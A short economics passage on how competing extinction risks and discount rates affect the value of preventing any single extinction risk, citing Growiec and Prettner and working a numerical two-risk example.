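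Other extinction risks can also weaken the reason to prevent a particular one. Growiec and Prettner show that a constant yearly risk from other causes has the same effect as a higher discount rate. With a 3% discount rate, people would give up 92% of consumption to avoid certain extinction in 100 years. Adding a 2% yearly risk from other causes raises the effective rate to 5%, and they would then give up only 27%. They would have only a 14% chance of surviving the other risks for 100 years, so they would gain much less from preventing extinction in year 100.

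They also treat exaggerated fear of extinction as an addition to the discount rate. This implies that more fearful people would pay less for safety, which makes sense only if the spending can't remove the danger they fear. If it can, removing the danger should also remove the reason for the extra discounting.

A planner who faces several risks should therefore consider them together. Suppose two separate dangers each have a 2% yearly chance of causing extinction, and the discount rate is 3%. The future is then worth about 14 years of present wellbeing, or 1/(0.03 + 0.02 + 0.02). Removing either danger raises this to 20 years, and removing both raises it to 33. If removing each danger requires sacrificing the equivalent of 8 years, neither is worth removing alone, because the gain is just under 6 years. Removing both is worthwhile, because it gains 19 years for a sacrifice of 16.
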